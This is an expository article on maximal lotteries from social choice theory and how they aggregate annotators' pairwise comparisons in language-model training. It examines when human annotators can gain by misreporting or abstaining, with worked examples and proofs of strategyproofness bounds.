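# Strategic misreporting and participation incentives for annotators under maximal lotteries

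## Annotators as voters: comparisons, margins and two ways to aggregate them

Maximal lotteries are a voting rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. The rule assigns a probability to each option rather than naming a single winner, and it bases these probabilities only on the results of head-to-head majority votes. Germain Kreweras first considered it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed it and studied it more closely in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). It has recently been used in training language models, where the people who compare a model's answers act as voters. Voters sometimes misstate their preferences or stay home because they expect a better result that way. Annotators could do the same, and maximal lotteries remove only some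 of the temptation.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, the people who supply the feedback, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. Developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a single score, to the pooled labels. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the difference r(y) − r(y′). Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in score can move a lot of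 probability from one response to another.

This procedure is easy to justify if all annotators want the same thing and differ only through carelessness, since pooling averages out their errors. It is harder to justify when they want different things. Suppose some annotators want a model to answer medical questions directly and others want it to send the user to a doctor. No single score can reflect both views, and the trained reward model will score one kind of answer above the other. In such cases, as Halpern and colleagues argue, reward modelling is a form of preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation.

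An annotator who works for the hourly wage and will never use the model may not care how the dispute is resolved, but one who will use it, or who wants it to handle a political or religious question in a particular way, does care. She can influence the model only through her labels, which the developer combines with everyone else's, so the label that serves her best may not be the true one. Whether the two differ depends on the rule the developer uses to combine labels.

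### Profiles and majority margins

We assume that each annotator ranks a finite set of responses to one prompt from best to worst, without ties. The list of these rankings is called the profile. In practice, annotators compare pairs of responses, but an annotator who labels every pair consistently has in effect reported a ranking.

The majority margin g(x,y) is the number of annotators who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, so g(y,x) = −g(x,y). A Condorcet winner is a response with a positive margin over every other response.

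Many profiles have no Condorcet winner. The following one, profile P, has five annotators and three responses.

| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | a | b |

Three annotators prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so g(a,b) = 1. Four prefer b to c and one prefers c to b, so g(b,c) = 3. Three prefer c to a and two prefer a to c, so g(c,a) = 1. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Whichever response a developer picks, a majority prefers another one.

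### The maximal lottery

A lottery is a probability distribution over responses, and it is degenerate if one response has probability 1. Language models fit this description well, since they sample their responses. To compare lottery p with lottery q, draw one response from each and look at the majority margin between the two. The average over many draws is the expected majority margin of p against q:

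Σ p(x) · q(y) · g(x,y), summed over all pairs of responses x and y.

A maximal lottery is a lottery p whose expected majority margin against every lottery q is at least zero. It is enough to check p against single responses, because the expected margin against a mixture is a weighted average of the expected margins against the responses in it. If a Condorcet winner exists, the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

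*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition in terms of win rates. When a random annotator compares a response drawn from a maximal lottery with one drawn from any other lottery, the maximal lottery's response wins at least half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Such a lottery always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle. The proof treats the margins as a game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first picks x and the second picks y, the second pays the first g(x,y), where a negative amount means the first pays the second. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because swapping the players' choices only swaps who pays. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has a value: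 the first player has a randomised strategy that secures at least this amount on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that concedes no more than this on average. In a symmetric game the value must be zero, since each player can break even by copying the other's strategy. Some randomised strategy, which here is a lottery over responses, therefore secures an average of at least zero against every opponent, and this is a maximal lottery. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

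Brandl and colleagues note that linear programming can find a maximal lottery efficiently, and that the lottery is almost always unique. In particular, it is unique whenever the number of annotators is odd and their rankings are strict.

For three responses in a cycle, the lottery has a simple formula. Let a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, as in profile P. The expected margin of p against each single response must be at least zero:

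- against a: g(c,a) · p(c) − g(a,b) · p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: g(a,b) · p(a) − g(b,c) · p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: g(b,c) · p(b) − g(c,a) · p(a) ≥ 0

Multiply the first line by g(b,c), the second by g(c,a) and the third by g(a,b), all of which are positive, and add the results. Every term on the left cancels, so the total is exactly zero. Three quantities that are each at least zero can only add up to zero if each of them is zero. All three conditions therefore hold with equality, and solving them gives

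p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = g(b,c) : g(c,a) : g(a,b).

The maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In profile P these margins are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1, so the lottery selects a with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each.

Response a does best because of the contest between b and c, even though a takes no part in it. In the game, only c beats a, and a player who picks c to exploit an opponent who often picks a risks meeting b and losing by three. The larger that loss, the more safely a player can favour a.

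### The Borda count and the two training methods

The Borda count is an older alternative to the majority margin. It gives a response one point for every other response that an annotator ranks below it, then adds up the points over all annotators. In profile P, a gets 5 points, 2 from each of the two annotators who rank it first and 1 from the annotator who ranks it in the middle. Response b gets 6, because two annotators rank it first, two rank it in the middle and only one ranks it last. Response c gets 4. The Borda count therefore returns b, while the maximal lottery returns b only one time in five for the same votes.

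Each rule has a counterpart in training. Reward modelling ranks responses by their Borda count, under conditions that strongly affect how easily annotators can exploit it. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that it approximates maximal lotteries.

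Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random annotator prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy, meaning a distribution over responses for each prompt, that no other policy beats more than half the time. With n annotators and strict preferences, the probability that a random annotator prefers x to y is 1/2 + g(x,y)/(2n), where g(x,y) is the majority margin. These probabilities are the payoffs in the contest between policies. Dividing the margins by 2n and adding 1/2 does not change which strategies are optimal, so the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the argument to annotators who are indifferent between two responses, provided that they pick either one with equal probability.

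The match is approximate because developers add a penalty to the game for moving away from a reference model, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes, and this penalty changes the equilibrium. The preference model is also only an estimate from a limited number of comparisons.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the correspondence on a small scale. They asked Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, to name its favourite colour among red, green and blue, and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated annotators. In one population, two out of every five annotators ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. A majority ranks blue first, but red has the higher Borda count, 7 points against 6. The model trained with a reward model answered red almost every time. The model trained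 with self-play preference optimisation, a close relative of Nash learning, answered blue almost every time. In a second population, three equally common rankings formed a cycle. The self-play method settled at roughly a third for each colour, whereas training with a reward model led to a single colour, even though the preferences favoured none.

These results agree with the theory, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters switched off the penalty and filled a tenth of each training batch with the three colour words in equal shares. Realistic prompts have an enormous number of possible responses, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect a strict Condorcet winner to be rare for such prompts.

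### How annotators can move the result

Under the formula for three responses, a label on one pair shifts the probability of the response outside that pair, which matters to anyone who wants to influence the lottery. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the population has three types of annotator, each with an opinion on only one pair. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 prefers 3 to 2. If the types are equally common, each response has probability 1/3. If type 1 shrinks to a share of 1/3 − ε and the other types grow by ε/2 each, responses 1 and 2 rise to 1/3 + ε/2 and response 3 falls to 1/3 − ε, even though type 1 has no opinion about response 3. A reward model would put all the probability on response 1 if ε is slightly above zero and on response 2 if it is slightly below. Munos and colleagues count the smoother reaction of the equilibrium as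 an advantage.

The smoothness lasts only while no margin changes sign. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with two groups of users who compare three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. All margins have the same size. If the population has slightly fewer English than Spanish speakers, the three-response formula applied to the pooled margins gives models 1 and 3 almost half the probability each. With slightly more English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, so a tiny change in who votes moves almost half of it. An individual annotator likewise has the most power where a majority is narrow, and two of the three majorities in profile P have a margin of one.

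She can use that power in different ways, which the theory treats separately because a rule that resists one may be vulnerable to another.

An annotator misreports a comparison when she marks the response she likes less as the better one. Reversing one label changes the margin by two, because one response loses a vote and the other gains it. In profile P, the annotator who ranks c first, a second and b third could mark a as better than c. The margin g(c,a) would then drop from 1 to −1, a would become the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery would give it probability 1. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting.

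**Coordinated misreports** occur when several annotators agree on what to mark. In profile P, no single annotator can overturn the margin of 3 between b and c, but the two who rank b first can do it together by both marking c as better than b. Response c then beats both others and has probability 1. Coordination requires communication and some trust, so it is harder than misreporting alone, but it can produce results that no annotator could produce alone.

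**Not taking part.** An annotator who stays away withdraws her honest labels without adding false ones. This moves each margin by one against her own opinion, whereas reversing a label moves it by two. If both annotators who rank b first leave profile P, a beats b by three votes to none and c by two to one. The maximal lottery then gives probability 1 to a, the response those two annotators like least. In social choice theory, a rule satisfies participation if nobody is better off by staying away, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this property among the attractions of maximal lotteries.

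The two who left are clearly worse off, but the annotator who misreported in favour of a is harder to judge. She ranks c first, a second and b third. With honest labels, a would be chosen with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each. Her lie makes a certain. This spares her b but also removes her chance of c, so we can't tell from her ranking alone whether she has gained.

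## How an annotator compares two lotteries, and what counts as a gain

Whether this annotator gains from lying depends on how strongly she prefers one response to another. Suppose c is worth 1 to her, b is worth 0 and a is worth some number t in between. The honest lottery is then worth 3t/5 + 1/5 to her on average, while the lie gets her t. The lie therefore helps her if t is above 1/2 and hurts her if t is below 1/2, so the same lie can help one annotator and hurt another who has the same ranking.

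Developers collect comparisons, which reveal the ranking but not t. To decide whether an annotator gains by lying, we need a way to extend a ranking of responses to a ranking of lotteries. Theorists have proposed several, some of which leave many pairs of lotteries unranked.

### Five ways to compare lotteries

Let p and q be two different lotteries, and write x ≻ y if the annotator prefers response x to response y.

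Deterministic dominance is the most cautious comparison. It ranks p above q if every response that p might return is better than every response that q might return:

x ≻ y whenever p(x) · q(y) > 0.

It might suit someone who wants to avoid uncertainty under any circumstances, as Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, suggests.

Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, introduced the sure-thing (ST) comparison, which ignores the part on which two lotteries agree. It ranks p above q under two conditions:

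- p(x) = q(x) for every response x that both lotteries can return;
- the annotator prefers the responses that only p can return to those that both can return, and prefers all of these to the responses that only q can return.

Stochastic dominance (SD) asks how likely each lottery is to reach a given level of the ranking. Lottery p is at least as good as q if, for every response x, it is at least as likely to return x or something better:

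Σ p(y) ≥ Σ q(y) for every x, where both sums run over x and all responses better than x.

It is better if at least one of these inequalities is strict.

A lottery's expected utility is its average value to the annotator. SD favours p over q exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits the annotator's ranking. Expected utility equals the utility of the worst response plus, for each step up the ranking, the size of the step times the probability that the lottery picks a response above it. If, for every step, p is at least as likely as q to pick a response above it, then p has at least as much expected utility whatever the sizes of the steps. If q is more likely to pick a response above some step, we can make that step large enough to give q the higher expected utility.

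The pairwise comparison (PC) draws one response from each lottery independently and asks which is more likely to be the better one. Lottery p is at least as good as q if

Σ p(x) · q(y) ≥ Σ q(x) · p(y), where both sums run over all pairs with x ≻ y.

PC always gives a verdict, though it may be a tie. Since it requires people to multiply probabilities, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, also define a simpler version, PC1, which applies only if at least one of the lotteries is degenerate. If p returns x for certain, PC1 ranks p at least as high as q when

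Σ q(y) over all y worse than x ≥ Σ q(y) over all y better than x.

A gain by deterministic dominance is also a gain by ST, a gain by ST is also one by SD, and a gain by SD is also one by PC. The first implication holds because two lotteries with no response in common satisfy the ST conditions if one dominates the other. The second holds because ST allows p and q to differ only by a shift of probability from worse responses to better ones, which SD always counts as a gain. For the third, q and an independent copy of q are equally likely to return the better response. If a lottery p that is better by SD replaces the copy, then for any response y, p is at least as likely as the copy to return something better than y and no more likely to return something worse. So p is at least as likely as q to return the better response.

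None of these implications can be reversed, as the following pairs show for an annotator with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c.

| Better lottery | Worse lottery | Most cautious comparison that ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| a 2/3, b 1/3 | c for certain | deterministic dominance |
| a 1/2, b 1/2 | b 1/2, c 1/2 | ST |
| a 1/2, c 1/2 | b 1/2, c 1/2 | SD |
| a 2/3, c 1/3 | b for certain | PC |

PC1 is part of PC. Neither PC1 nor SD implies the other. PC1 ranks the last pair and SD does not, while SD ranks the third pair, which PC1 cannot compare because neither lottery in that pair is degenerate.

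### An example with four responses

Brandt and colleagues illustrate the differences with an annotator who ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and three lotteries. Lottery p returns b for certain, q returns a or d with probability 1/2 each, and r returns b or c with probability 1/2 each.

| Pair | SD | PC1 | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and r | p is better | p is better | p is better |
| p and q | no verdict | tie | tie |
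| q and r | no verdict | no verdict | tie |

An annotator prefers p to r under all three comparisons, because r differs from p only in moving half of the probability from b down to c. Deterministic dominance and ST rank none of the pairs. They can't rank even p and r, because both can return b, but with different probabilities.

SD does not rank lottery q against p, because someone who strongly wants a may prefer q and someone who fears d will not. PC ranks them as tied, because q returns something better than b half the time and something worse the other half. PC also ranks q and r as tied, for the same reason.

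These verdicts don't fit together. By PC, r is as good as q and q is as good as p, yet p is better than r. PC preferences are therefore intransitive, even though the annotator's ranking of the responses is perfectly consistent. With other probabilities the ties turn into a strict cycle, as Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show for the same ranking:

- c for certain beats the lottery with a at 2/5 and d at 3/5, because it returns the better response with probability 3/5;
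- this lottery beats the one with b at 3/5 and d at 2/5, by 10/25 to 9/25, with a tie in the remaining cases;
- that one beats c for certain, again with probability 3/5.

Theorists know this as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. It can't arise under expected utility, which gives every lottery a single number.

### Strong and weak protection

If a comparison leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked, we have to decide whether a lie counts as a manipulation when it leads to a lottery that is incomparable with the honest one. Under strong strategyproofness it does, because the honest lottery must be at least as good as every lottery the annotator could obtain by lying. Weak strategyproofness requires only that no lie leads to a clearly better lottery. With SD as the comparison, Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, state the difference in terms of utility: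 a lie violates the strong form if it raises the annotator's expected utility for at least one utility function that fits the ranking, and the weak form only if it does so for all of them.

The lie in profile P benefits the annotator for some values of t but not for others, so it violates the strong form for SD but not the weak one. Under PC she is indifferent, since replacing the honest lottery with a for certain is as likely to spare her b as to deprive her of c. Because PC ranks every pair of lotteries, its strong and weak forms coincide. For PC1 only the weak form makes sense. Brandt and colleagues point out that even a rule that ignores all labels and gives every response equal probability would fail the strong form, because that lottery is not comparable to itself under PC1.

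Strong SD-strategyproofness implies PC-strategyproofness, which implies the weak forms for SD, PC1, ST and deterministic dominance. The strong form gives a developer the most assurance, but a rule can fail it because of a utility function that no real annotator has. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, proposes choosing a set of plausible utility functions and requiring only that annotators with those functions cannot gain by lying. If the set contained only utility functions that rate the first choice much higher than the second, for instance, the lie in profile P would not violate this requirement. The developer would then need to know something about how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, which pairwise comparisons do not record.

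Group-strategyproofness requires that no group of annotators can misreport together so that every member gains. In profile P, the two annotators who rank b first, c second and a third can make c certain by misreporting together. Both gain under PC, because with probability 3/5 they prefer c to the outcome they would have got by reporting truthfully, and with probability 1/5 they prefer that outcome to c. Under SD, the two lotteries are incomparable.

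Participation conditions also vary in strength. Basic participation requires that an annotator find the lottery with her labels at least as good as the lottery without them. Strict participation adds that she must prefer the lottery with her labels whenever any lottery would be better for her than the one she gets by abstaining. A deterministic rule can hardly satisfy strict participation, since adding one annotator often doesn't change the outcome, but a randomised rule can reward her with a very small shift in probability.

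Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, distinguish two participation requirements for groups. Ordinal participation requires that no group can make every member better off, according to SD, by staying away. The stronger requirement uses PC. Each member's score is the probability that taking part returns the better response minus the probability that staying away does, and the group's scores must sum to at least zero. Some members may therefore lose by taking part, as long as others gain at least as much on this scale.

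The names for these properties vary between papers. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017), for example, uses "SD-strategyproofness" for the strong form, while Aziz and colleagues use it for the weak one, so papers can appear to contradict each other when they are about different properties.

| Property | Names in use |
|---|---|
| The honest lottery is at least as good by SD as the result of any lie | "SD-strategyproofness" (Lederer; Brandt and colleagues; *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution*); "strong SD-strategyproofness" (Brandt); "strong strategyproofness" (Brandt and Lederer) |
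| No lie leads to a lottery that is better by SD | "SD-strategyproofness" (Aziz and colleagues; Brandt); "weak SD-strategyproofness" (Brandt and colleagues); "weak strategyproofness" (Brandt and Lederer) |
| Taking part brings a strict gain whenever one is possible | "strict participation" (Brandt and colleagues); "very strong participation" (Brandt; *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution*) |

### Expected utility or pairwise comparison

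Expected utility is the standard account of choice under risk. If annotators follow it and the developer knows only their rankings, SD is the natural test, because it counts a change as a gain only when expected utility rises under every utility function consistent with the annotator's ranking. Those who prefer PC doubt that people have such utilities. Brandt argues that even people who think they can put numbers on their preferences are likely to choose those numbers arbitrarily. Expected utility also requires independence: if someone prefers p to q, she must prefer a coin toss between p and a third lottery to the same coin toss between q and that lottery. Brandl and Brandt cite a long series of experiments, beginning with Allais in 1953, in which people systematically violate this condition.

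PC needs only the ranking, and its defenders interpret it in terms of regret. An annotator who follows PC picks the lottery that is less likely to leave her wishing she had picked the other. Brandl and Brandt add a theoretical argument. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship can combine arbitrary rankings into a consistent collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences and in which the preference between two options doesn't depend on a third. Brandl and Brandt allow lotteries as outcomes and drop the demand for transitivity. They find that, with at least four options, a rule can treat everyone equally and meet both of these conditions for arbitrary rankings only if individuals compare lotteries by PC. The collective's most preferred lottery is then the maximal lottery. This explains why PC appeals to people who study maximal lotteries, but it only identifies which preferences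 would be convenient to combine, and whether annotators have them is an empirical question.

Experiments give some evidence that people choose intransitively, but little for PC in particular. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, gave 100 participants eleven sets of three gambles for which PC predicts a cycle, and some of the choices appeared to form cycles. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that their tests could not properly separate intransitive preferences from a mixture of different transitive ones. His own analysis still found evidence against transitivity, but it also rejected PC as a description of what people chose. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, took the reanalysis as broad support and said he had no firm view on which direction the cycles should take.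 An earlier review of more than 20 studies, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, had found no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity.

Critics also regard intransitivity as irrational. Someone with a strict cycle among three lotteries might pay a small fee to exchange each for the next and end up with the one she started with, having lost money. Brandl and Brandt reply that this "money pump" works only because she is not offered mixtures of the three lotteries. If she could choose among all mixtures, she would find one to which she prefers no other and would have no reason to trade it away. Cycles do little harm to the definition of strategyproofness, which only compares the honest lottery with each alternative, but they may leave an annotator with several profitable lies and no best one.

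A more serious problem is that PC ignores how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another, and Brandl and Brandt concede that their theory cannot account for this. Suppose an annotator compares three answers to a medical question: a is thorough, b is adequate and c recommends a dangerous dose. Under PC, the annotator prefers a model that returns a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3 to a model that always returns b. This holds however dangerous the dose is, because PC depends only on how often one model does better, not by how much. With only three responses, PC compares any lottery with the middle response as expected utility would if that response were worth the average of the other two. That is a reasonable guess if we know nothing about the annotator, but a poor one when the worst response is dangerous.

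### When the lottery is a model

Most of this debate concerns a single draw, such as an election held once, but a deployed model answers the same kind of prompt thousands of times. Brandt notes that the probabilities in a lottery can also represent shares of a divisible good, such as time or money, and this interpretation suits a model's answers well. If the model returns c with probability 1/3, about a third of its users will see c.

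This favours expected utility. If an annotator cares about each answer separately, the model's value to her is the sum over all its answers, and the average per answer approaches the expected utility of the lottery. This holds whatever her attitude to risk, and the doubts about independence are much weaker, because she is adding up outcomes that will nearly all occur. In the medical example, she counts the full harm of a thousand dangerous answers in every three thousand. SD is then the right test for a developer who sees only rankings, since a lottery that is better by SD has a higher total for any utilities consistent with those rankings.

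The appeal to regret, by contrast, is much weaker when no single draw decides the outcome. PC does fit an annotator with a stake in a win rate, such as one who is paid when one model's answers beat another's in head-to-head comparisons. Businesses do use incentives of this kind, as Butler and Pogrebna observe, but most people who care how a model behaves are not paid this way.

Some annotators care about the mix of responses a model gives. One might want a model to answer a political question from the left half the time and from the right half the time, and dislike a model that always takes one side, even her own. When Brandl and Brandt apply their theory to public budgets, they warn that it cannot represent diminishing returns, where each further share of the money does less good than the last. Expected utility has the same limit when it values each answer separately. Under either theory,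 no mixture can be better than always returning the annotator's favourite response, so neither is a reliable guide to which lies would benefit an annotator who wants balance.

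## The case for maximal lotteries: lies that cannot pay

Maximal lotteries fail the strongest definitions of strategyproofness, as the lie in profile P shows. Their defenders claim only that annotators can't lie to get the results most worth lying for, such as replacing a response that is certain to be chosen with one they prefer.

### When most annotators agree on the best response

An absolute winner is a response that more than half of the annotators rank first. It beats every other response by majority, so the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. The other annotators can't prevent this, even if they all coordinate and label pairs however they like, because the majority's labels alone decide every comparison that involves the absolute winner.

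The annotators in the majority have no reason to lie either, since they already get their favourite response every time. A coalition whose members all want to gain therefore can't include any of them, and without them it can't change the result. This argument works for any way of comparing lotteries, including expected utility, SD and PC, as long as nobody prefers a lottery to getting her favourite response for certain.

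The Borda count offers no such protection: in the experiment with colours, it passed over the majority's favourite.

The guarantee requires the majority to agree on a single response. Suppose 60% of annotators want a model to answer a medical question directly but are evenly divided over which of two phrasings is best. Neither phrasing is an absolute winner, although one may still be a Condorcet winner.

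### Replacing one certain response with another

Suppose response a is the Condorcet winner under honest labels, and a coalition wants to make response b certain instead. Its members all prefer b to a. To succeed, they need b to beat a, but they already mark b as better than a when they are honest. Lying therefore can't win b any more votes against a, so a still beats b.

If every possible set of reports had a Condorcet winner, this argument would be enough, because a lie could only replace one certain response with another. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) cites a stronger result by Campbell and Kelly. When the number of voters is odd and their reports always produce a Condorcet winner, choosing that winner is the only strategyproof, non-dictatorial rule that can return every option. But a developer can't guarantee that reports will always produce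 a Condorcet winner, and liars may be able to create a cycle where honest labels have none.

Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, gives an example with 15 voters. Here they are annotators who compare three responses:

| Annotators | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 3 | a, c, b | a, c, b |
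| 2 | c, a, b | c, a, b |

With honest labels, a beats b by 8 to 7 and c by 13 to 2, so a is the Condorcet winner. The seven annotators who prefer b falsely mark c as better than a. Now c beats a by 9 to 6, a still beats b by 8 to 7, and b beats c by 10 to 5.

The Schulze method, a voting rule that also picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, resolves such a cycle by deleting the narrowest majority. Here that is the majority for a over b, so b wins and the seven liars are certain to get their favourite. Under the maximal lottery, the formula for three responses gives probabilities of 5/9 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/9 for c. The lie gives b a chance of winning, but a is still more likely to win, and the liars now risk getting c, which they like least.

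### The sure-thing theorem

Aziz and colleagues extend this protection to lotteries. They prove that no annotator or coalition can lie to obtain a lottery that every liar prefers, under the sure-thing (ST) comparison, to the one honest reports would produce.

The theorem is about strict maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is strict if every response it never returns has a negative expected margin against it. The responses it can return have an expected margin of zero against it. At least one strict maximal lottery always exists, so a unique maximal lottery is strict.

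The proof is by contradiction. Let p be the lottery from honest labels and q the lottery after the lie, and suppose every liar prefers q to p by the ST comparison. Call a response "old" if only p can return it, "new" if only q can, and "shared" if both can. The definition of ST then implies that each shared response has the same probability in p and q, and that every liar prefers new responses to shared ones and both to old ones.

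We first need to know what happens when a response y that p never returns loses votes against some other response. The lottery p remains a strict maximal lottery. Response y does no better against p than before, and the other responses do exactly as well as before, because p never returns y. (Aziz and colleagues claim, more strongly, that the whole set of strict maximal lotteries stays the same. This can fail when there are several, but the theorem doesn't need it.)

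This lets us remove most of the differences between the honest and reported labels without changing p or q. Take any pair where a liar prefers y to x but marks x as better.

- If p never returns y, add the false label to the honest labels. This weakens y, so p is still a strict maximal lottery.
- If p can return y but q never returns x, correct the false label in the reported labels. This weakens x, so q is still a strict maximal lottery.
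- If p can return y and q can return x, then y is old or shared and x is new or shared. Unless both are shared, the liar must prefer x to y by the definition of ST, which contradicts her preference for y. So both are shared.

The two sets of labels now differ only on pairs of shared responses.

Next, take an old response x. Its expected margin against p is zero, because p can return x, and its expected margin against q is negative, because q can't. Shared responses contribute the same amount to both, since they have the same probabilities in p and q and x has the same margins against them in both sets of labels. The difference must therefore come from the other responses:

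Σ q(z) · g(x,z) over new z < Σ p(z) · g(x,z) over old z.

We multiply both sides by p(x) and sum the inequalities over all old responses x. The right side sums to zero because each pair of old responses appears twice, once with g(x,z) and once with g(z,x) = −g(x,z). The left side therefore sums to a negative number, so old responses lose to new ones on average.

The same argument applies to new responses, which have an expected margin of zero against q and a negative expected margin against p, so new responses lose to old ones on average. The two conclusions contradict each other, because one side's average margin is the negative of the other's. So the liars can't all prefer q.

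The proof deals with each false label separately, so it applies to any number of liars. It also applies to liars whose labels are intransitive, such as a over b, b over c, and c over a. This is useful for training data because annotators label pairs, and their labels need not form a ranking. Brandt counts the ability to handle intransitive and incomplete preferences as an advantage of rules based on majority margins.

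### What the sure-thing theorem rules out

The theorem implies that no coalition can replace one certain response with another that all its members prefer. A coalition also cannot replace a set of possible responses with a different set if all its members prefer every response in the new set to every response in the old one. Many familiar rules fail even the first test when ties are broken at random. Aziz and colleagues list the Borda count, plurality with a runoff and several others.

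The theorem doesn't show whether a lie helps the annotator if it only changes how likely each response is, because the ST comparison never ranks one lottery above another when both can return the same responses. It also doesn't rank the two outcomes in Hoang's example, because both can return a, but with different probabilities.

Aziz and colleagues accept that ST-strategyproofness is rather weak, but they defend it by comparison with other rules. Maximal lotteries are also SD-efficient, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for every annotator and better for some. Aziz and colleagues suspect that a rule with this property can't offer much more protection against lies. However, their reasoning depends on allowing voters to be indifferent between options. If all rankings are strict, as we assume here, random dictatorship is SD-efficient and satisfies the strong form of SD-strategyproofness.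 It draws one annotator and returns her favourite response, so it can't guarantee choosing an absolute winner.

### Lies that start or end with a certain response

The ST comparison leaves out many lies that an annotator might find attractive. If her honest labels guarantee outcome a, she may be willing to risk something worse for a good chance of something better. The PC1 comparison covers such cases. Brandt and colleagues state that maximal lotteries are weakly PC1-strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain under PC if the lottery is degenerate before or after her lie.

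*An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) states a theorem about lies told when honest reports would produce a Condorcet winner. The paper omits the proof for lack of space, but we can derive the result directly from the definition of a maximal lottery, and the derivation also gives a bound for coalitions.

Let a be the Condorcet winner under honest labels, and let m be its smallest margin over another response. Suppose k annotators lie and the resulting lottery is q. Define a liar's PC gain as the probability that q returns a response she prefers to a, minus the probability that it returns one she likes less than a.

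Under honest labels, every other response loses to a by at least m. Since q returns one of these responses with probability 1 − q(a), its expected margin against a is at most −m(1 − q(a)). Under the reported labels, q is a maximal lottery, so its expected margin against a must be at least zero. The lies must therefore raise this margin by at least m(1 − q(a)).

With honest labels, the contribution of the k liars to the expected margin is exactly the sum of their PC gains. With false labels, they can contribute at most k(1 − q(a)), by marking every other response as better than a. So the lies can raise the expected margin by at most k(1 − q(a)) minus the sum of the gains. Combining the two statements gives

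sum of the liars' PC gains ≤ (k − m)(1 − q(a)).

If k is no larger than m, the coalition's gains add up to at most zero, so its members can't all gain. A single liar therefore can't gain, because k is 1 and m is at least 1. If m is larger than 2k, a remains the Condorcet winner because each liar can shift a margin by at most two, so the lies change nothing.

Suppose 101 annotators compare several responses and the Condorcet winner's narrowest victory is 56 to 45, a margin of 11. Up to five liars can't change the result. Six to eleven may be able to change it, but they can't all gain. With twelve or more, the bound no longer rules out a gain for every liar. In Hoang's example the margin is only 1, and the seven liars each gain 2/9.

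A similar bound holds for lies that end with a certain response. Let p be the honest lottery, let b be the Condorcet winner under the reported labels, and let m′ be its smallest reported margin. Under these labels, the expected margin of b against p is at least m′(1 − p(b)), of which the liars contribute at most k(1 − p(b)). If we replace their false labels with honest ones, they contribute the sum of their PC gains instead, and the expected margin must then be at most zero, because p is a maximal lottery for honest labels. Hence

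sum of the liars' PC gains ≤ (k − m′)(1 − p(b)).

Again, a single annotator can't gain by lying. Together, the two bounds imply that maximal lotteries are weakly PC1-strategyproof, provided that a response is chosen with certainty only if it is a Condorcet winner.

### Breaking ties

This last condition matters when there are several maximal lotteries. Consider four annotators with the rankings a, b, c; a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a. Responses a and b tie, as do b and c, while a beats c by 3 to 1. Every mixture of a and b is a maximal lottery, and so is choosing b for certain. Suppose the developer's rule returns b. If the first annotator instead reports a, c, b, then c beats b by 3 to 1. Choosing b for certain is no longer a maximal lottery, but choosing a for certain still is. If the rule now returns a, she has obtained her favourite response instead of b by misreporting her preference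 between b and c.

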